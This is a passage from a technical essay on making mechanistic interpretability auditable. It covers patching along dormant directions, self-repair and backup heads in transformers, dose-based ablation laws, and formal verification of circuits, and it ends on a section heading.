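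*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

The study of specificity covers short tasks and fairly small models. The researchers leave open the possibility that larger models have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

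### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

If heads are too coarse and neurons too fine, an auditor might look for a unit in between, such as a single direction in a component's activations. Researchers can patch one direction and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a vector of length one, patching from $a$ into $b$ along $v$ gives

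$$b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\, v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a model's activations along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show how. Suppose that the activation is $(1, 0)$ on one prompt and $(-1, 0)$ on the other. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, but no later component reads it, so it is disconnected. Later components do read the second coordinate, but it is always zero on such prompts, so it is dormant. Now patch from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

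$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and later components respond to it. Patching either coordinate alone or copying the whole activation would not change the output. The diagonal patch changes the output because it uses the difference in the disconnected coordinate to set the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the MLP of GPT-2 small's ninth block, which earlier experiments had found unimportant for the indirect-object task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations are disconnected. The researchers optimized a direction to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent after they removed its disconnected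 part. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference.

The same search gave a more convincing result in the residual stream after that block. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. After removing the part of the direction that does not affect the mover heads' queries, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the stream because every update at a position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

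That property makes the stream well suited to experiments, but it also makes private channels hard to maintain there. The researchers looked for directions in the stream after the ninth block that no later head's queries could read, and found none. The queries of the 36 later heads have 2,304 dimensions in total, three times as many as the stream. The researchers could separate relevant from irrelevant directions only by limiting the analysis to the three mover heads.

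In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, and that a patch which exploits this reveals a fact about the network's geometry. They also consider the evidence weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. A large relative fall in the logit difference can reflect a tiny change in behaviour, such as a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in response to this point that several components often carry the same signal, and that three with an effect this large would together change the prediction.

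Another objection in the reply concerns a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third activation therefore carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, only 20 per cent of the patch's effect survived, so the test would reject the correct direction. This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the whole effect survives. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the toy network cannot show that the test distinguishes the two.

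The two groups agree on the practical point that the MLP carries little information about the names' positions. Wu and colleagues also found that this information is less localized than the circuit suggests. Patching a direction fitted to the ninth block's whole attention output produced the expected answer in about 48 per cent of cases. The figure was below 20 per cent for the block's two inhibition heads together and zero for any single head. This measure counts only changes in the model's answer, so it misses small contributions from single heads.

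How much a dormant pathway matters depends on the contract. A statistical contract covers ordinary inputs, which don't activate the pathway, so listing the pathway would lengthen the interface for no benefit. For a worst-case contract, the auditor must show that no permitted input can activate the pathway.

### Contracts for shared parts

Localization still gives an auditor much of the material for a contract. It identifies the components to examine and suggests what they should guarantee, and in the indirect-object case it also supplied an assumption about the input. But many things may influence even a small set of components, and many behaviours may depend on it, so the auditor has to identify those influences and behaviours separately.

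There is a good argument that circuits do not need to be separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility that training produces operations that support many behaviours, and that this reuse helps models generalize. Programs on a computer similarly share a file system, and they don't each need their own because its contract holds for every program that uses it. An auditor could likewise certify a shared head once, then let the contracts of many circuits rely on its guarantee.

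Some heads seem suited to a single guarantee that covers several uses. In the Llama model without instruction training, three of the 17 components shared by the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks were heads. One sends 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends mainly to the body of the prompt, including the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect-object sentences. Induction heads also continue repeated text, but in the indirect-object circuit the inhibition heads use their output to locate the first appearance of the repeated name. A guarantee about the vector that an induction head writes could cover both uses, because it leaves interpretation to the components that read the vector.

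Such a contract would have to hold for every task that relies on the head. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head's role could change between tasks. If the head responds to different facts, its own guarantee may fail. If only its output's effect on later components changes, the guarantee can still hold, but the auditor must check those components' contracts for each task.

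The other 14 shared components in the Llama model are whole MLP layers, with 8,192 neurons each. The researchers suggest that such layers store knowledge, convert tokens into a useful form or adjust information about position, but they did not test this. An auditor would have to work out what these layers guarantee before certifying any of the six circuits.

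## Predicting how the rest of the model responds to a change

Engineers also want a contract to state what happens when a component fails or someone replaces it. The obvious test in a transformer, ablating the component and measuring how much the model's behaviour degrades, is unreliable because every later component reads the altered stream and may write something different in response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a small example of self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head's write directly raises the logit of the right token by 0.5, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The outputs of later components and the final normalization change in response and make up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. An auditor who relied on the ablation would put the head's contribution at 0.2, but that figure holds only as long as no one modifies the later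 components.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first observed self-repair in the indirect-object circuit, where heads called backup name movers took over from the ablated name mover heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top prediction in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses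 together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The MLPs' response need not involve any backup. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one reads that write and subtracts $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A true backup would do nothing until the early component failed, but this later component was already subtracting in the intact model. An auditor can observe the subtraction without changing the model, but may have to ablate the early component to discover a backup.

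Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They found self-repair across model families and sizes, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair more than compensated for the ablation, and the prediction improved.

Part of the self-repair came from normalization. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the final division leaves the remaining signals larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treated the figure as a rough guide. A few neurons also contributed by subtracting less after the ablation, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.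 Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

Researchers looking for circuits can often tolerate this noise, because the most important components stand out even when ablation understates their effect. A contract has to state the size of the effect, and without a rule for predicting how the rest of the model responds, it could only list test results.

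### Ablations as uncontrolled doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a rule, but that standard ablations hide it. They asked four instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted.

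In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons, which they call the core, that strongly support the right verdict. They then described any change to a core neuron by its position between the neuron's normal activations on the two statements. If $a$ is its activation on the statement in question, $m$ the midpoint between that and its activation on the partner, and $v$ the value the researcher inserts, the dose is

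$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 1. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of $(0-1)/(4-1) = -1/3$, which pushes it slightly towards "false". If the activations were 4 and 2 instead, the midpoint would be 3 and the same ablation would give a dose of −3, far outside the neuron's normal range for the pair.

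Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but in the study the dose for single pairs was as large as 5.1 in either direction. Replacing it with the activation from a random statement in such a set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. Standard ablations therefore give different prompts different doses, so even a perfectly regular response would look noisy.

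### A response that follows a line

To measure how a later neuron responds, Ahmad and colleagues placed one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to the same dose on both statements of a pair, measured on each statement from the core's own normal activation there.
2. They recorded the later neuron's activation on the partner statement.
3. They inserted that activation into the run on the original statement, with the core still at its dose, and measured how far the verdict margin fell.

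The verdict margin is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. The fall in step 3 is the later neuron's contribution, $E$. If it is positive, the neuron supports the right verdict, and if it is negative, the neuron opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions roughly follow

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the neuron's contribution depends on the core, and "own" is the contribution that remains at dose 0. The fit uses the same slope for true and false statements but lets "own" differ between them. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A neuron with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

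For example, a neuron in the last block of the Mistral model promotes words such as "false", yet it works against the correct verdict on both true and false statements. Its slope is −0.40, and its "own" term averages −0.39. The table compares the line with the measured contributions, averaged over true and false statements.

| Dose of the core | Contribution on the line (logits) | Measured contribution (logits) |
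|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.16 |
| −5 | +1.60 | +1.62 |
| −7 | +2.40 | +1.59 |

At dose 0, the line gives a contribution of −0.39, which is 0.40 higher than in the unmodified model. The neuron still pushes against the right verdict, only less strongly, and the slope that produces the rise existed before anyone changed the core. An ablation study would nevertheless record the rise as compensation.

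The line fails beyond −1, where the core receives activations more extreme than either statement produces. For this neuron, the line is too low at −3 and much too high at −7, because the response levels off. They agree at −5 only because the measured curve happens to cross the line near there.

### How well the law holds

Giving the core a dose of −1 cut the total verdict margin by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent, depending on the model, which is a large share for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands. However, this dose reverses the core's signal rather than just removing it. If the margin responded linearly, a dose of 0 would cut it by only about half as much.

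Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later neurons and other single directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. Because the directions were selected this way, these proportions are weak evidence about the rest of the model.

The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict new measurements at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error, weighted by measurement precision. The curvature hardly changed the slopes, so the line is a usable approximation.

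Two further checks suggest that the slopes come from the trained network, not the method. The main counterweights also responded in the base models, before instruction training, and normalization explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases checked. Rushing and Nanda found a larger share, but the results are compatible because deleting a write tends to shorten the stream's vector, while swapping it for another need not.

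The weights also help predict which neurons will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's write direction with the directions each later neuron reads, much as the coupling coefficient does. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. It does not show whether a neuron is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the neuron's contribution in the unmodified model. An auditor could use it to choose which neurons to test, but would still have to run the tests.

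Slopes for separate core neurons do not add. In Mistral, changing both core neurons at low doses moved the later neurons by more than the sum of the two separate effects, while in Gemma the joint effect was smaller than the sum. A clause about one failing neuron therefore cannot be extended to two by adding their separate effects.

The main study covers a single task, in which the model gives a one-word verdict. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, treating two mover heads as the core and swapping the two names in each sentence. Of the ten later heads in the circuit that this change can reach, seven follow the law. All seven are counterweights, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them backups. The steepest slope is −0.89, for a head that suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict, and the next steepest is −0.13.

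Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third had a curved response because it received the core's signal largely through the suppressing head. When the researchers controlled the suppressing head as well, the third head's response became nearly straight. An auditor therefore has to know which readers receive the signal through other readers before writing a clause for each.

### Backups that stay silent

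Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components on the intact model. Their method ablates each candidate head with the main heads working and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is in the second case.

In the indirect-object circuit, removing three mover heads together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examines only the intact model.

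This result is compatible with the law. For example, a head with an "own" term of 0.3 and a slope of −0.3 contributes $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$ in the unmodified model and 0.3 at dose 0, so it looks dormant even though its response is linear. A head that stayed at zero until the core's signal fell below some threshold would violate the law, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such heads.

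In both cases, the auditor has to disturb the core to see the response, and the response depends on which components fail. Gong and colleagues repeated their test on sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, and the accuracy of their ranking of the backups fell below chance. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so a contract can realistically cover only the failures an auditor has thought to test.

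### Less repair in larger models

Measurements from a small model may also be a poor guide to a larger one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task and accounted for the whole effect on the score:

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalization}.$$

The deficit is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and the harm is the fall in the final score. Release is the score regained because suppressing heads subtract less, and backup is the net change in all other components. A third term covers the change in the final normalization. When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which release restored 0.32 and backup 0.51, so reduced suppression explains only part of the repair in that model.

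They then compared six Pythia models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters regained about 0.55 logits and ended slightly better than before. The one with 12 billion regained only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of about 0.38. One reason is that the larger model's suppressing heads normally subtract only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model, so reducing their suppression can restore less.

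The trend was similar when Gupta and colleagues stored the heads' weights with only four bits per number, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest, though not steadily. This kind of change resembles a company's update to a deployed model more closely than ablation does. An auditor who found it harmless in a small model could be badly wrong to assume the same of a large one.

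### Putting the response into a contract

Self-repair means that no contract for a single head can promise a fixed effect on the answer. The head's contract can still limit what the head writes, because that does not depend on later components. The effect on the answer belongs in the contract for the whole system, which can derive it from clauses about the readers. For the Mistral neuron, such a clause might read as follows, with an illustrative tolerance:

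- **Assumption:** the input is a true-or-false statement of the kind tested, and the core's dose is between −1 and +1.
- **Guarantee:** the neuron's average contribution is within 0.05 logits of $-0.39 - 0.40\lambda$.

The assumption is more likely to hold when a component is replaced than when it is removed. A retrained component whose activations stay within the old range would satisfy the assumption, while setting the component to zero can produce a dose far outside that range. The guarantee applies to an average because Ahmad and colleagues scored their predictions on averages over hundreds of statements. Unequal doses may explain much of the variation Rushing and Nanda saw between single prompts, but a contract for single prompts would need a direct test of this explanation.

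To predict the model's answer, the auditor also has to combine the readers' clauses. Ahmad and colleagues measure each reader's total contribution, including its effects through other components, so adding these figures would count some effects twice. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by adding only direct contributions. Their method can also show that readers are missing, because the list is incomplete if the listed readers' changes and the normalization term do not explain the gap between deficit and harm. A match does not prove that the list is complete, since omitted changes can cancel. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in a final layer make small changes of this kind after an ablation, and those changes might not cancel on other inputs.

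## Proving that a circuit keeps its contract

Most of the evidence so far comes from sampled inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated region. Researchers have proved such statements about circuits mainly in small networks, and in one larger model only after its author had rebuilt parts of it.

### From single inputs to regions

The neuron in the three-dimensional example reads the stream along $(0, 1, -1)$. Suppose that every input in some region puts the second entry of the stream between 2.9 and 3.1 and the third between 0.9 and 1.1. Two subtractions then bound the neuron's reading for all of these inputs, even if there are infinitely many: it lies between $2.9 - 1.1 = 1.8$ and $3.1 - 0.9 = 2.2$. Software for verifying neural networks carries bounds like these from layer to layer, usually as linear functions instead of fixed intervals, to bound the output.

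This method loses precision. If the two entries always rise and fall together, the true reading stays at 2, but the intervals do not include that relationship, so the verifier may fail to prove something true. It can split the region into smaller pieces and try again, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply such a verifier to circuits. Let $G$ be the whole network, $C$ the circuit and $\bar C$ everything else. Write $f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha)$ for the circuit's output on input $x$ when the other components have the values $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if it agrees with the full network, to within a tolerance $\delta$, throughout a region $Z$ of inputs:

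$$\| f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed list of constants, such as zeros. This extends the usual sufficiency test from a sample to a region, but it still holds the surroundings constant.

The second definition varies the surroundings. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each reference input $x_j$,

$$\| f_C(x_j \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in H_{\bar C}(Z),$$

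where $H_{\bar C}(Z)$ contains every combination of values that the other components take on some input in $Z$. This is a contract in the standard form:

- **Assumption:** the components outside the circuit have values that they would jointly have on some input in $Z$.
- **Guarantee:** on the reference inputs, the output is within $\delta$ of the full network's output.

The assumption takes one line to state, however many components it covers, but it is much harder to check. An auditor would have to determine whether a single input in $Z$ produces a given list of values for all the outside components. A separate range for each component would be easy to monitor, but it would allow combinations that never occur, and the circuit might fail on some of those.

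The guarantee also covers only the outside components' influence on the circuit, not the circuit's influence on them. The outside values come from another run, so they do not respond to the circuit, and no frame condition protects other behaviours from it.

### Giving the verifier two networks at once

Standard verifiers check a single network, but both definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, the two halves receive the same input, and the components missing from the circuit are fixed at their constants in the copy. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$.

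For patching robustness, the two halves take separate inputs. The full network runs on a varying input $z$, while the circuit runs on the reference input. Extra connections copy the values of the full network's non-circuit components into the circuit. A version with three branches proves both properties together, allowing the input and the surroundings to vary at the same time.

To find a circuit, the algorithm starts from the whole network and removes each component in turn if the property still holds without it. A conventional search checks this on a few inputs, while the provable search runs the verifier at every step. Each query therefore involves the full network as well as the circuit, so the search does not get the reduction in work that the assume-guarantee rule is meant to provide by analysing the parts separately.

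### Results on four vision networks

The experiments use small image networks, not language models. The network with the most components, a photograph classifier, has 72. Each circuit covers small regions around three images, usually from the same class. In the table, "conventional" means a search that sets components outside the circuit to zero and checks only the images themselves.

| Network and components | Property | Average size, conventional / proved | Conventional circuits that pass | Time per proved circuit |
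|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 72 filters | input | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| | patching | 65.1 / 65.6 | 46.4% | 90 min |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | input | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| | patching | 32.6 / 34.3 | 38.0% | 48 min |
| Handwritten digits, 34 neurons | input | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| | patching | 20.0 / 17.0 | 58.0% | 12 min |
| Aircraft taxiing, 8 filters | input | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |
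| | patching | 5.8 / 5.4 | 57.1% | 3 min |

All the proved circuits pass because the search keeps only what the verifier has certified. The more informative result is how often the conventional circuits fail despite being about the same size. The conventional search takes well under a second. The pass rates for conventional circuits exclude cases in which the verifier timed out, which were at most 5 per cent for input robustness but 31 per cent for patching robustness on photographs.

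The circuit sizes for the two properties are not comparable, because the experiments used different tolerances or regions. On photographs, the patching test allowed the correct class's logit to move by only 0.1, and even the conventional circuits kept 65 of the 72 filters. The input test allowed 2 logits on photographs and digits and 5 on traffic signs, so a certified circuit could still choose a different class from the full network. When Hadad and colleagues required the digit circuits to preserve half the winning class's lead over the runner-up, the certified circuits had 12 neurons on average.

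The proved circuit grows quickly as the region of inputs gets larger. For digit images, raising the permitted change in each pixel from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average proved circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. An auditor who wants a contract to cover a wide range of inputs may therefore need a circuit that includes most of the model.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

A small circuit makes a shorter contract, but a search can stop at a circuit with superfluous parts. A toy network with two binary inputs shows how. Its six components compute

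$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with the same operation. Equal terms cancel, so its output is $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks the circuit | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
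| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

In the locally minimal example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, much as a later component in a transformer can erase an earlier write. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, so testing components one at a time makes both look essential. But the circuit still works if both are removed.

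For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log n$ queries, while finding a locally minimal one can take about $n^2$. A single pass of $n$ queries finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a circuit with both kinds of robustness, provided that the region for the surroundings includes the region for the inputs and that any values the components take on different inputs can also occur together. The last condition is very demanding because the first layer's values in a layered network determine the second's, so values from two different inputs usually cannot be mixed. If this condition fails, the certificates of robustness still hold, but the circuit is no longer guaranteed to be subset-minimal.

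To find the smallest circuit, the researchers search for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Under the same condition, the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. Even with 34 neurons and blocking sets of at most three, this took thousands of queries per image.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

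A verifier given only the weights has to treat a network as an arbitrary calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation of how a network works shortens a proof of its performance. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP or normalization.

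In these models, the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the model into its three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
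| Also use how the head chooses numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The three paths are the choice of position, the copying of content, and the direct route from the embedding to the output. Separating them makes it possible to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and infer the rest. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

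Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its worst possible value. Replacing the unexplained parts with zero or an average may happen to be harmless, but a proof must hold in the worst case, so whatever the explanation leaves out lowers the guarantee. When they simplified the choice of position to a single direction, models that fitted the simplification better tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same kind.

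The methods in the last two rows of the table differ in how they treat quantities that depend on the same variable. Suppose one part of the model contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, with $y$ between −1 and 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −2, because each minimum uses a different $y$. Before taking the minimums, the better method moves the part of one term that varies with $y$ into the other term. An auditor who separately bounds two components that read the same stream loses accuracy in the same way.

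*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to grade explanations. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A good explanation gives a tight bound with little computation. Later studies have extended the method, including to networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems that includes modular addition.

The method's main difficulty was with the single head. The matrix that determines where the head attends acts almost entirely along one direction, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying this matrix as a whole causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones, and when the researchers simplified each factor separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They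 call this problem compounding structureless noise, and suspect that such errors often stay small for reasons that have no short explanation.

### Composing partial explanations

An auditor may explain each layer well and still explain the whole model poorly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four axioms that distinguish explaining the layers well from explaining the model well. The paper divides the network into successive steps and pairs each with a step in a readable program. One function translates the network's internal vectors into the program's symbols, and another does the reverse. Each axiom requires agreement on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

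| | Internal symbols match | Final output survives a substitution |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |
| All steps up to a given point | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |

The substitution in the right-hand column replaces steps of the network with those of the program and runs the rest of the network as usual. The top row does not imply the bottom row at the same error rate, because errors can add up across steps. If each of twelve steps gives a wrong symbol on at most 1 per cent of inputs, the steps together may fail on up to 12 per cent. For a hundred steps, that limit reaches 100 per cent, so this argument guarantees nothing. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require a direct test of the combined steps. They point out that a well-known analysis of a transformer trained on modular addition had tested its steps only one at a time.

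Their example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables has a solution. It is right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. In their account, the first block parses the formula into clauses, and the second tries assignments of true and false. They check the axioms on test formulas and calculate a confidence interval for each error rate, so the contract is statistical and is not proven for every formula.

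The translation into symbols is the most useful part for an audit. It supplies the dictionary of directions that the residual stream lacks, and it limits how errors spread, because a small disturbance that doesn't change the symbol disappears in the translation. But the translation has to capture whatever later steps use, and finding one that does for a large language model's stream is an unsolved problem.

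### How error bounds grow with depth

Without such a translation, errors in the vectors themselves carry over from layer to layer. Suppose each layer adds an error of at most 0.01 and can multiply the error it receives by at most $r$. The bound after layer $k$ is

$$e_k = r\,e_{k-1} + 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_k = 0.01 \cdot \frac{r^k - 1}{r - 1}$$

if $e_0 = 0$ and $r$ is not exactly 1.

| Largest multiplication per layer | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 96 layers |
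|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 1.05 | 0.16 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ |

If a later component tolerates a disturbance of 0.5, the audit of a 12-layer model succeeds with a multiplier of 1.05 and fails with one of 1.5. At 96 layers, the depth of the largest GPT-3, even 1.05 is far too large. A small change in the multiplier can matter more than a large improvement in how well the auditor explains each layer.

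A block adds its own output to its input and passes on the sum, $x + F(x)$. If $F$ can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $L$, the block can stretch it by at most $1 + L$, which is the block's multiplier. The 1 comes from the residual stream, which carries every earlier error forward in full. A block might subtract some of that error, but a bound based only on $L$ can't account for this, so the multiplier never falls below 1. Without the additive path, the multiplier would be $L$, which could be less than 1. The stream also helps, because blocks that make small adjustments have multipliers close to 1.

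The multipliers for real transformers can be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers while limiting the size of their weight matrices. They combined limits for the components to calculate a limit on how much the whole model could amplify a change in its input. A 145-million-parameter model with a limit below 10 predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4 per cent, they had to raise the limit to $10^{264}$.

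That number reflects the method of calculation more than the model's typical behaviour. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the enormous limit and 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, and they note that tighter calculations exist. Still, an auditor could not get a usable contract for this model by multiplying component limits together, and could get only a statistical one by measuring it.

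### The largest verified transformer circuit

The largest transformer with a proven circuit-level guarantee appears to be the size of GPT-2 small. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in that model that decides whether a quotation should close with a single or double quotation mark. The circuit consists of the embedding, the first MLP and one attention head, and three connections join these to each other and to the output.

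The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and four properties:

- The circuit chooses the right mark on every prompt.
- Changes that should not matter, such as different text inside the quotation, do not affect the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary on some prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every entry of the final stream changes by up to 0.01.

The last property is a small contract about interference. With no normalization before the output, each logit is a weighted sum of the stream's entries. Let $m$ be the lead of the right mark over the wrong one, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their output directions. The worst possible change of size $\epsilon$ in every entry reduces the lead by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u_1 - u_2$, so the choice is safe exactly when

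$$m > \epsilon\,\|u_1 - u_2\|_1.$$

The smallest tolerance on any of the prompts was 0.015 per entry.

Somani had to change the model to obtain this guarantee. He started with a GPT-2-sized model trained with simpler functions inside its attention layers and MLPs. He then removed all 25 normalization steps through further training, which raised prediction loss by only 0.0087 nats. Next, he replaced the query-key calculation in the circuit's head with a short program that picks positions by fixed rules, and trained only the head's value and output matrices further. The guarantee therefore applies to this rebuilt model, and Somani does not claim that the original contains the same circuit.

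Attempts to find an exact circuit in the model as trained had failed. A quote circuit with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. One error in 512 is negligible for most research on circuits, but it refutes a claim about every prompt. For the similar task of closing a square or curly bracket, the search reached 512 out of 512 only with a circuit that included all 144 heads.

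The verified circuit also shares the residual stream with the rest of the model. Before any program went in, removing the two heads the search first selected for the quote task still left the model right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so a backup route covered 98.1 per cent of them. The formal proof sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so it extends to the full model only where the full model's final stream stays within the tolerance of the isolated circuit's final stream. On the listed prompts, Somani could settle the question by running the full model, which got all 1,280 right. For an open-ended set of texts, an auditor would need a bound on everything the other components write.

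### The shared stream and the cost of verification

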